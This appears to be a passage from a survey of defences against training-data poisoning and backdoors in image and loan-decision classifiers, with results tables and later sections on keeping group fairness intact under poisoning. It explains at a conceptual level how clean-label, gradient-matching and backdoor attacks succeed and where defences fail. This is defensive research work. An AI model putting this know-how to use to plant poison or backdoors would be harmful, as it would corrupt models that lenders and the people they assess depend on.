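Here sⱼ is the similarity between the candidate's representation and that of verified picture j, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get. The defender removes the candidate if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and a candidate picture of a frog has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean frogs and 0.1 to the other 18 pictures. Its score is 0.98, so the defender removes it. If its similarity were 0.6 to the poisons and 0.7 to the clean frogs, the score would be 0.21 and the defender would keep it.

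The CIFAR-10 tests used feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, each with three limits on pixel changes. SAGE kept attack success to at most 5% and found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. Against gradient matching, it removed fewer than 900 pictures, compared with more than 19,000 for EPIC. Across the three attacks, between 35% and 51% of the pictures SAGE removed were clean.

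The table compares how the defences perform against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, where the attack changes each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and against bullseye polytope on Tiny ImageNet, where the limit is 8.

| Dataset | Defence | Poisons found | Pictures removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep k-NN | 39 of 500 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
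| CIFAR-10 | EPIC | 60 of 500 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAGE | 480 of 500 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | – | – | 30% | 61.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Deep k-NN | 78 of 250 | 220 | 20% | 55.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | EPIC | 87 of 250 | 40,036 | 30% | 55.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SAGE | 126 of 250 | 187 | 10% | 61.7% |

SAGE was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where it found only about half of the poisons. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the drop from 30% to 10% is a drop from six successful attacks to two, which could be due to chance. Even zero successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

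Deep k-NN removed fewer than 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. On Tiny ImageNet it removed about as many pictures as SAGE, but accuracy fell by almost six points with Deep k-NN and not at all with SAGE. Removing so few pictures should hardly affect accuracy, so the models may have differed in some other way, such as their training settings. If so, that difference may also explain part of the fall in attack success. This doubt doesn't apply to SAGE in the CIFAR-10 tests of feature collision and bullseye polytope, where its accuracy stayed within about two points of the undefended model's.

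SAGE cut the success rate of four clean-label backdoors from 90–94% to 13–46%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. Another defence, FLARE, cut the success rate to 10% or less but left the model only 46–55% accurate.

The defender has to find the first two poisons. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, an inspector who recognised every poison would need to check about 200 pictures on average to find two. An inspector with the same detection rate as the professional labellers in the inspection study would need to check about 1,400. SAGE's results also depend on which clean pictures the defender verifies. When the researchers chose them at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures.

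Nobody has yet tested SAGE against an attacker who prepares for it. Such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, so that two examples reveal little about the rest, but this might make each poison less effective.

Defenders can also alter every picture instead of removing some. *PureVQ-GAN* (2025) compresses each picture into entries from a fixed codebook and reconstructs it from them, which tends to remove tiny pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of the gradient matching and bullseye polytope attacks to 0%, with accuracy between 91% and 95%. There are no such changes to remove when the attacker uses genuine records.

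### When poison resembles honest data

Filters that remove unusual records can do harm if the poison isn't unusual. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied this in models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan (*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, January 2026). Their attacker balances raising the model's error against keeping the poison close to what a clean model would predict. The penalty for being conspicuous is smallest about one standard deviation from the clean prediction, where many honest records also lie.

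They tested several defences on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances:

- TRIM repeatedly fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors and fits it again.
- SEVER removes records whose gradients are outliers.
- Huber regression keeps every record but gives large errors less weight.

When the attacker put most weight on stealth, most of these defences produced a larger error than using no defence. Neural networks showed the same pattern as linear regression. Even against attackers who ignored stealth, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

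Filtering out the records with the largest errors can increase the error that poisoning causes. Suppose a bank predicts the same interest rate for everyone by averaging its records. It has 70 honest records, half at 9% and half at 11%, so the right answer is 10%. The attacker adds 30 records at 11%, each identical to an honest one, and the average rises to 10.3%. The bank knows how many records are poisoned but not which ones, so it removes the 30 with the largest errors. All of these are honest records at 9%. The average of the remaining 70 is about 10.9%, so the filter has nearly tripled the error.

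Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which fits a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. Poisoned records that conflict with the genuine ones increase this uncertainty, which widens the range of records the defence accepts, so it discards fewer genuine ones. Using it doesn't require knowing how much of the data is poisoned. It did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned.

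These attacks aren't strictly clean-label, because the attacker can change the number to be predicted as well as the features. The attacker also controls far more of the data than in most of the earlier examples, and wants to raise overall error. But the weakness doesn't depend on false labels, since all 30 planted records in the interest-rate example could be real loans.

### Training so that single records matter less

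A defender who can't identify the poison can try to weaken every record's influence. One way is strong augmentation, which randomly changes the pictures during training. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so a mixture of 70% frog and 30% aeroplane gets a label in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture onto another and mixes the labels by area. Cutout blanks out a rectangle. MaxUp makes several altered versions of a picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

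A targeted attack usually works by bending the decision boundary around one image. Training on blended examples makes this harder because the network's predictions then change gradually between classes. CutMix can also cut a trigger into pieces.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. In some tests, the attacker knew the defence and designed the poison on a network trained with it. The table includes differentially private training, explained below.

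| Training method | Attack success | Success when the attacker knows the method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Private, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Private, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Contrary to the paper's title, the two kinds of augmentation that cut the attack's success rate to 5% also lowered accuracy, by about five and six percentage points. The kinds that lowered accuracy less left the attack working at least 45% of the time. Only MaxUp still stopped most attacks when the attacker had prepared for the augmentation.

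CutMix did better against a simple backdoor in which every picture in one class contained a small patch. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 36% and raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise that class. Mixup didn't help, probably because the patch stayed visible in the blended pictures. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports that CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1% in a similar test.

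### Practising against poison

Ordinary adversarial training protects a finished model from altered inputs by showing it altered inputs during training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted it to poisoning. Several of them had also designed gradient matching. For each batch of pictures, their method works as follows:

1. Split the batch at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets.
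2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the pretend poisons slightly, so that learning from them would push the network towards that wrong label.
4. Train the network on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their correct labels.

The defender thus trains the network to classify targets correctly while it learns from poison aimed at them. The defender doesn't know the real target, so uses each picture as the target in turn. Designing poison for every batch takes a lot of computation, but five small adjustments are enough, compared with 250 in the original attack, because the defender can use the network's current weights and the attacker has to guess them.

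Yang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in a shortened training run. When half of each batch served as poison, gradient matching succeeded 1% of the time instead of 25%, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.7%. Training took about two hours instead of 15 minutes. When the attacker could make changes twice as large, success fell from 90% to 10%. Using three quarters of each batch as poison cut success to 0% but lowered accuracy to 88.0%.

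The defender has to decide in advance how large a change to prepare for, but an attacker who chooses genuine records isn't bound by that limit. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poison designed to counter adversarial training. It made ordinary adversarial training and two improved variants ineffective, though this doesn't show that it would defeat the version above.

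### Differentially private training

Researchers developed differentially private training to stop models from revealing what is in individual records. At each training step, the program calculates a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together and adds random noise to the sum. One record can therefore change the weights only by a limited amount, and the noise hides small changes.

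In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. This limits the effect of poisoned records, but the limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds more of them. If the factor is 1.1 for one record, it is about 2.6 for 10 records and 117 for 50.

Private training stopped nearly all attacks that weren't designed for it, but it made models much less accurate. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it cut the success of gradient matching from 45% to 2% and accuracy from 95.0% to 80.7%. In the table above, an attacker who knew about the defence still succeeded 40% of the time. Adding less noise preserved accuracy but barely hindered the attack. Geiping and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the breadth of the guarantee, which covers any change to a record, not only the changes a poisoner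 would make. In January 2025, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* still listed weaker models as a significant drawback.

The measurements for all three training methods date from 2020 to 2022, before the strongest clean-label backdoors described earlier, such as the one that needed only 20 pictures. The measurements may therefore overstate how well the methods work now.

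### Proving a limit with a vote

A new attack can overturn a good test result, but it can't overturn a proof. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the idea of voting among models trained on separate blocks of data into a certificate that works with neural networks:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the record's own contents, so a new record can't move any others.
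2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. For each new case, the models vote, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or deleting one record changes one part of the training data, and so at most one model's vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 to approve a loan. If the attacker adds or deletes 19 records, the worst possible result is 51 to 49, and the loan is still approved. With 20 changes the vote could be tied, and the decision would depend on the tie-breaking rule. Replacing a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the decision is guaranteed to survive only nine replacements.

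This certificate holds whether the planted records are altered, mislabelled or genuine. The order of the data doesn't matter either, because Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part before training and fix the random seed. That blocks the ordering attack described earlier, unless the attacker controls the training program. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

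The cost is that each model sees only a small part of the data:

| Dataset | Parts | Changes certified for at least half of test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates in principle, but on CIFAR-10 the individual models became so inaccurate that the certificates shrank. Each altered picture counts as two changes, so nine changes cover only four altered pictures out of 50,000, while the gradient-matching attacks above altered 500. In the loan example, the 60 swaps count as 120 changes. To certify a decision against them, the bank would need at least 240 parts even if every model agreed, and each part would have only about 40 records.

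Levine and Feizi have a second version that tolerates several hundred changes on CIFAR-10, but it covers only flipped labels. It trains every model on all the pictures without their labels, so it depends on the pictures being clean, a condition that a clean-label attack violates.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each record to train several models. However, better voting may not add much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n clean records to classify a case correctly, a training set of N records can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns as efficiently as possible from its part of the data. Larger certificates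 would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

### Certificates that use limits on the attacker's changes

The voting certificate allows for the worst possible planted records, even though many attackers alter pictures only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) showed how a defender can make use of limits on the size of these alterations. The defender trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training set with random noise added to its features. The defender also adds noise to the new case, and the models then vote on it.

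The noise makes it hard to tell a slightly altered record from the original. The proof measures this difficulty with an f-divergence between P, the distribution of noisy samples from the poisoned data, and Q, the distribution of noisy samples from the clean data. An f-divergence is the average of f(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from Q, where f is a convex function and f(1) = 0, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If f(x) = |x − 1|/2, the result is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If this distance is t, poisoning can change each answer's expected share of the vote by at most t. A 70–30 vote is therefore safe if t is below 20 percentage points.

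Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 10,000 records, and each model is trained on 20 records drawn at random. About 18.2% of the models receive at least one altered record. Without noise, all of these votes must be treated as if they could change, so t is 18.2 points and the 70–30 vote is only just safe. Now suppose each altered record moves a distance of at most 1, and the defender adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. Rose and Oprea's formula then gives a limit of about 3.7 points. If the attacker can also add a trigger of size 1 to the new case, the limit rises to about 21 points and the vote is no longer certified. A trigger is hard to defend against because it affects every vote, including those of models trained on no altered records.

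Rose and Oprea tested clean-label backdoors on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. With 2% of the training data poisoned, more than 45% of test pictures were both correctly classified and certified. An earlier method, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, could certify almost no pictures when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The new method takes a lot of computation because it trains 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The defender estimates the vote from a finite number of models, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

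The certificates rest on several assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker replaces existing records and never inserts or deletes any.
- The number of replaced records stays below a stated limit.
- Each replacement differs from the original by no more than a stated distance, and any change to its label stays within a stated limit.
- Any trigger also stays within a stated size.

The certificates cover only small changes. In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, could be at most 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value by 8/255 makes a total change of about 1.7. On MNIST, noise helped substantially when the limit was 1, but by a limit of 2 it added almost nothing to the certificate from random sampling alone. Swapping one genuine loan record for another can easily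 exceed such limits, and the certificates do not cover adversarial sampling, which inserts new records.

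## Defences that protect group outcomes

Researchers usually judge a poisoning defence by the model's overall accuracy and by how many attacks on single predictions the defence stops. A defence can do well on both measures and still leave one group exposed, or even harm that group.

### From certified predictions to a limit on the gap

Certificates for individual predictions also limit how far poisoning can move the gap between groups. Suppose a bank tries to certify every prediction on a test set against a stated number of altered training records. Let u0 be the share of minority predictions that it can't certify, and u1 the same share for the majority. If the attacker stayed within the stated number, every certified prediction is the one that clean data would have produced. Poisoning can therefore have moved the minority's approval rate by at most u0 and the majority's by at most u1. The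 demographic parity gap is the difference between these rates, so poisoning can have moved it by at most

u0 + u1.

The invented bank in the background section approves 30% of the minority and 56% of the majority, a gap of 26 points. If it can't certify 15% of its minority predictions and 5% of its majority predictions, a model trained on clean data would have a gap between 6 and 46 points.

The bank can narrow this range by checking which decisions lack a certificate, because poisoning can only have turned an approval into an uncertified refusal or a refusal into an uncertified approval. Suppose uncertified approvals make up 5% of the minority's decisions and uncertified refusals 10%, while the majority's figures are 3% and 2%. The minority's clean approval rate then lies between 25% and 40%, the majority's between 53% and 58%, and the gap between 13 and 33 points. The same method bounds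 the equal opportunity gap if the bank counts only people whose true label is favourable.

This calculation needs a separate certification rate for each group. If the bank certifies 95% of all predictions and the minority is 10% of the population, the uncertified 5% could be half of the minority, and the gap could move by 50 points. If the bank certified 95% of each group, the limit would be 10 points. If it certified only half of each group, the limit would be 100 points, which rules out almost nothing. The voting certificate reached a rate of one half on CIFAR-10 against nine changes.

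The limit can also overstate how far an attacker can move the gap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* points out that an attacker may be able to change either of two predictions but not both. If those two predictions are the whole test set, one from each group, u0 + u1 is 200 points, but the attacker can move the gap by only 100. A certificate for the whole test set at once would be tighter, but the paper's method for calculating one is slow.

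Even a tight limit only compares the bank's model with the one it would have trained on clean data, which may itself be unfair.

### Why one group may have fewer certified predictions

Voting certificates depend on how many of the models make the same prediction, and models trained on few records from a group tend to make different predictions for that group. Suppose the bank in the loan example splits its 10,000 records into 100 parts and trains one model on each. Each part has about 45 high-scoring applicants from the majority but only about 5 from the minority. In both groups, 60% of the high scorers repay, and each model approves a group's high scorers if at least half of those in its own part repaid.

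By chance, about 91 of the 100 models will approve the majority group's high scorers, but only about 68 will approve the minority group's. The majority's approval is safe against up to 40 added or deleted records, and the minority's against only up to 17. An attacker who can make 20 changes therefore cannot change the outcome for the majority but may be able to change it for the minority.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, measured such differences for ordinary decision trees that don't use voting. Their method calculates the possible range of each quantity in the tree if some records were wrong. For example, if 80 of the 100 people in one branch repaid and up to 10 labels could be wrong, the true share is between 70% and 90%. That whole range is above half, so the method can certify the prediction, provided the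 tree would still split the data the same way.

On COMPAS, Meyer and colleagues allowed for false labels on up to 0.4% of the training records, or about 18 people. They could certify the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. The best split was the same for every group, but it separated the two outcomes less cleanly for Black people, so fewer false labels could change the result. Failure to certify a prediction doesn't prove that an attacker can change it, because the method overestimates the possible ranges. But when they altered the data at random, more predictions also changed among Black people than among White people.

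The result depends heavily on which errors the certificate allows for. When only the negative labels of White people could be wrong, the differences between groups almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate. On the Adult census data, Black men's rate was only about five points below the rates of other groups.

Smaller or disadvantaged groups don't always have less stable predictions. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) used census data from five US states to compare how often income predictions stayed the same when the training data could contain errors. Black people had higher rates than White people in Georgia and Louisiana, while White people had much higher rates in Oregon. Men had higher rates than women in every state except Wisconsin. A bank therefore has to measure u0 and u1 on its own data.

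### Filters can remove genuine minority records

Suppose 90 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants have similar incomes and debts, but the majority applicants defaulted and the minority applicants repaid. A nearest-neighbour filter that ignores group would remove the 10 minority records, because most of their neighbours defaulted. The bank would lose genuine records that an attacker might also have left out.

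In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this problem with EPIC, the filter that removes isolated pictures during training. One task was to tell land birds from water birds, and the smallest group was water birds photographed on land. The other was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where the smallest group was blond men. EPIC removed nearly all the poison but also removed pictures of the smallest group at a similar rate.

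The table measures the harm by comparing ordinary EPIC with a version that could not remove any pictures of under-represented groups. The accuracy figures are for whichever group the model classified worst.

| Task and attack | Small groups kept | Ordinary EPIC | Overall accuracy, ordinary EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, false-label backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.0% |
| Birds, subpopulation attack | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.2% |
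| Birds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 94.6% |
| Blond hair, false-label backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 94.0% |

The overall accuracy does not reveal a problem. However, only the 14-point drop on blond hair is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and each experiment was run only three times. Gradient matching is the only clean-label attack in the table. The researchers made its poison by altering pictures from the smallest group, which may have made it harder for EPIC to separate the poison from that group's clean pictures.

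Methods that help small groups can also amplify poison. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model, finds the records it gets wrong, and repeats those records more often in a second round of training. This helps minorities that the first model handles badly, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that it also repeated at least 98% of the poison. A false-label backdoor on CelebA succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated records. The evidence for clean-label poison is much weaker. Gradient matching, a clean-label attack, succeeded on 20% of its targets when the poison was repeated and 13.3% when it was not, a difference of one target out of 15.

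Combining the two kinds of method didn't solve the problem. A filter strict enough to stop the attack removed so many minority records that few were left for the second method to repeat.

Filters that compare the training data with a trusted set could avoid this if the trusted set had enough people from each group. A random set of 100 records would include only about one person from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggested balanced trusted sets but did not test them.

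A model may also learn less about small groups under private training, because the gradients that private training shortens often come from records the model gets wrong, and the added noise is the same however small a group is. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov on private training's uneven effect on accuracy. But private training also limits the influence of each poisoned record, so it could protect a small group from an attacker with only a few records. The accuracy figures for private training in the previous section are averages over all test pictures, so they don't show which effect is larger.

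### Training against worst-case unfairness

Zeng and colleagues, who designed the attack on face attribute classifiers, also proposed a defence called robust-fair training. It repeats two steps:

1. The defender alters each training picture slightly, within a fixed limit, in whatever way makes the current model's predictions most unfair. For this step, the defender measures unfairness with the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, so that it can calculate how each pixel affects the result.
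2. The defender trains the model on the altered pictures with their existing labels. It averages the loss within each demographic group first, then averages the groups' results, so every group counts equally. If one group has 900 pictures and another has 100, each picture in the smaller group counts nine times as much.

The table shows how the defence performed against the image-by-image attack on LightCNN-9. The equalised odds gap here is probably the sum of the two differences in error rates.

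| Prediction | Gap before attack | After attack | With defence | Balanced accuracy after attack | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" (CelebA) | 0.039 | 0.543 | 0.246 | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 0.054 | 0.139 | 0.133 | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Age (CelebA) | 0.058 | 0.626 | 0.205 | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| Age (FairFace) | 0.130 | 0.701 | 0.316 | 71.5% | 68.5% |

The defence removed more than half of the gap in three of the four tasks, but hardly reduced it in the smiling task. None of the gaps returned to its original level. Accuracy usually improved, but on FairFace it fell by three points. Against the group-wide attack on FairFace, it fell from 72.5% to 66.5%.

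Zeng and colleagues gave the defender the same limit on pixel changes that the attacker had used, which a real defender wouldn't know. They also trained on balanced data, so most of the protection probably came from the altered pictures and little from weighting the groups equally. There is no formal proof that the defence works. It prepares the model for small changes to pictures, so there is little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who selects genuine records.

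### FR-Train: learning from a small trusted set

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, combine a fairness method with a small trusted set. They train a classifier together with two other networks, called discriminators:

- The fairness discriminator tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's prediction. If it can do no better than chance, the model satisfies demographic parity.
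- The robustness discriminator receives a mixture of training records with the classifier's predictions and trusted records with their real labels. It tries to tell which is which. If poison has distorted the classifier, its predictions won't fit the pattern in the trusted records, and the discriminator will find this easy.

FR-Train trains the classifier to predict the training labels while making both discriminators fail. It also weights each record by the robustness discriminator's output, so records that resemble the trusted ones count more.

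In tests on real data, Roh and colleagues flipped labels within one sex, poisoning 10% of the training data. They measured fairness as the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one. On COMPAS, FR-Train kept almost the same fairness ratio (0.84 before the attack and 0.85 after) and accuracy (67.6% and 67.0%). For a similar method without the robustness discriminator, the ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.81 and accuracy fell from 68% to 57%. On Adult, FR-Train's ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.85, while its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.9%.

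The trusted set was only 5% of the size of the training data. Roh and colleagues built it by paying online workers to guess each person's outcome from the recorded features, and combined up to 11 guesses per person. On COMPAS, the combined guesses were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which was right 66% of the time. About a third of the "clean" labels were therefore wrong, but FR-Train did almost as well with them as with real outcomes. This is encouraging for a bank that can't obtain perfect records, but relying on it would be risky if the workers shared a prejudice about one group.

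In a test on synthetic data, a trusted set of 5% was enough. But a trusted set of 0.1%, which was at most two records, made the model worse unless the defender reduced the robustness discriminator's influence.

Roh and colleagues did not test FR-Train against clean-label poison, and they give no guarantee about how much poison it can withstand. The best evidence on poison with correct labels comes from the annotation-flipping experiment described earlier. FR-Train did best of the three fair learners in that experiment, but its gap between groups still more than doubled.

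### FLEA: comparing several sources

A learner with several separate sources may not need a trusted set. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, assume that the data come from several suppliers, such as hospitals or bank branches, and that more than half of the suppliers send clean data. FLEA compares every pair of sources in three ways:

- **Discrepancy** is the largest difference between the error rates that any one rule has on the two sources.
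- **Disparity** is the largest difference between the demographic parity gaps that any one rule has on them.
- **Disbalance** is the difference between the shares of people who belong to a given group.

FLEA adds the three numbers to get a distance between two sources. Suppose three of five sources are clean. Each clean source is close to itself and to the other two clean ones, so its third-smallest distance is small. A harmful source can be close only to itself and to the other corrupted source, so its third-smallest distance is large. FLEA keeps the three sources with the lowest third-smallest distances, merges them and trains an ordinary fair learner on the merged data. It can keep a corrupted source only if that source resembles the clean ones so closely that training on it does little harm.

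The theorem applies when the clean sources come from the same population and each source has n records. With enough data, the error and parity gap of every rule in the class, measured on the merged data, differ from their true values by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as much data about halves the difference. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Konstantinov and Lampert, which applies when the learner has one dataset and can't tell which parts to trust. FLEA loses its advantage if the sources are merged before it filters them.

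FLEA is suited to defending against an attacker who controls whole data suppliers, such as one corrupt branch office. Its guarantee wouldn't hold if the attacker scattered marked points through every source. For example, corrupting 2% of the data across five branches could leave no branch clean.

Iofinova and colleagues tested FLEA against ten kinds of manipulation. One is clean-label in the strictest sense: it replaces some of a source's records with genuine records from the same group that have the opposite label. The table gives the largest average demographic parity gap across all the manipulations.

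| Data | Corrupted sources | No filter | FLEA | Clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 5 | 22.4 points | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 2 of 5 | 21.1 points | 5.5 points | 3.8 points |
| US census, by state | 20 of 51 | 26.6 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| US census, by state | 25 of 51 | 26.1 points | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |

These results show that filtering need not harm group fairness. But FLEA could discard an honest branch that serves an unusual population, such as one where most customers belong to the minority. When the minority is 10% of the target population, FLEA's theorem requires the total variation distance between each clean source and that population to be below about 0.6 percentage points. US states almost certainly differ by more, so the theorem does not guarantee the good results on census data.

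The proof covers only demographic parity. FLEA must also train two classifiers for every pair of sources, which becomes slow when there are thousands of sources.

### Collaborative learning: Fairis and FairMean

In collaborative learning, organisations train a shared model without exchanging their records. Each organisation, called a client, trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the records, so it can't inspect or filter them, but it can change how much weight each client gets in the average.

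Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, give less weight to clients whose models treat groups unequally. Client k reports a score F_k, the equal opportunity gap of its model on its own data. Its weight is

ω_k = (η − F_k) / Σ_j (η − F_j),

where η is a number slightly above 1. Suppose η is 1.01 and three banks report gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Their weights are 45%, 45% and 10%.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a client's weight always falls as its own reported gap grows, that no client's weight reaches zero, and that a biased client can't get the weight of a perfectly fair one. The server also shortens any update longer than a limit C, so that an attacker can't make up for a small weight by sending a huge update. A client with weight ω can therefore move the shared model by at most ωC in each round.

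All of this assumes that malicious clients are a minority and report their scores honestly. But an attacker willing to bias a model would presumably also lie about its score. Even an honest bank could report a misleading score if it calculated the score from poisoned data. For example, the annotation flips described earlier can make an unfair model appear to have no gap.

The tests used three clients, one of which trained its model to be unfair. On credit card data from Taiwan, the attacker could widen the gap while keeping its accuracy within four points of normal. Fairis reduced the attacker's weight from a third to between 15% and 27%, depending on the strength of the attack. On Adult, weaker attackers kept slightly more than a third of the weight, because the honest clients' models were even more unfair than theirs.

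Giving the attacker less weight didn't always make the results fairer. Under the strongest attack on the Taiwan data, the honest clients' gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 whichever method the server used. Trivedi and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a comparison with FairTrade, an earlier method that had limited a similar attack well.

Methods based only on local gaps also cannot rule out a gap across the combined data. Suppose bank A has 99 majority repayers and 1 minority repayer, bank B has the reverse, and the shared model approves every repayer at A and refuses every repayer at B. Neither bank has a gap between groups, but across both banks the model approves 99% of majority repayers and 1% of minority repayers.

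Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, address a different kind of fairness, in which the shared model should work about equally well for every client. A common approach gives more weight to clients with high losses, but clients with poisoned labels also tend to have high losses. FairMean multiplies each client's update by

1 + κ·z/(z + τ),

where z is the client's loss and κ and τ are positive settings. This multiplier rises with the loss but never exceeds 1 + κ. If both settings are 1, a loss of 1 gives a multiplier of 1.5 and a loss of 9 gives 1.9, so a poisoned client can't gain unlimited influence by having an enormous loss.

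The guarantee is about how close training gets to a point where small adjustments no longer improve the honest clients' objective. Poisoning adds an error term that grows with the square of the share of poisoned clients. The proof assumes that the honest clients' gradients are bounded, that the poisoned clients' gradients stay within a fixed distance of the honest average, and that poisoned clients change only their labels and otherwise follow the training procedure.

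Zheng and colleagues tested FairMean with ten clients, two of which had poisoned labels. On CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, the lowest accuracy among honest clients was 52.0% with FairMean and 37.6% with plain averaging. The best competing method reached 50.8%, so it also achieved much of the improvement over plain averaging.

FairMean would help a social group only if that group were concentrated at particular clients, such as a bank branch in a minority district. A client's average loss doesn't measure how the model treats different groups among that client's data. The method also targets false labels, so its results don't show how it would handle clean-label poison.

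### Auditing the finished model with trusted data

An audit can find a gap without identifying the poison or even knowing whether there was any. The auditor runs the finished model on trusted records and compares the groups. To detect a difference d between two approval rates near p, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people from each group. For a gap of 10 points and rates near one half, n is about 390. A gap of 5 points takes about 1,570 people per group, and a gap of 2 points about 9,800.

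These numbers apply when the auditor samples the same number of people from each group, 390 from each or 780 in total. With a simple random sample from a population with a 10% minority, the auditor would need about 2,200 people, about 220 of them from the minority.

An audit of equal opportunity needs more applicants because it counts only those who would repay. If 40% would repay, the auditor needs about 980 applicants from each group to find 390 who would. The bank also has to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could learn this by approving a small random sample of applicants regardless of the model's recommendation, and accepting some losses.

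A model may be unfair even if the measured gap between groups isn't statistically significant. With 390 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a measured gap of 3 points is compatible with a true gap of 10. A large gap doesn't prove an attack, because a model trained on clean data can have one too. To look for the cause, the bank could train a second model on trusted data and compare the two.

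Audits of this kind have three blind spots:

- **Triggers.** A backdoor has no effect on trusted records that lack the trigger.
- **Subgroups nobody examines.** A subgroup that makes up 5% of the minority would contribute only about 20 of the 390 people.
- **Poisoned audit data.** If the audit records come from the same source as the training data, the attacker can distort both. This could hide a real gap or create a false one, and the bound of Blum and colleagues allows the largest distortions for the smallest groups.

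The auditor should choose the audit records. If the bank employee who prepared the training data chose them, that employee could select real decisions that make an unfair model look fair.

### Tracing records and controlling their order

To defend against attacks that use only genuine records, the bank can control who chooses the records and who decides their order. The controls below are based on how the attacks work, not on experiments that measured how much the controls help.

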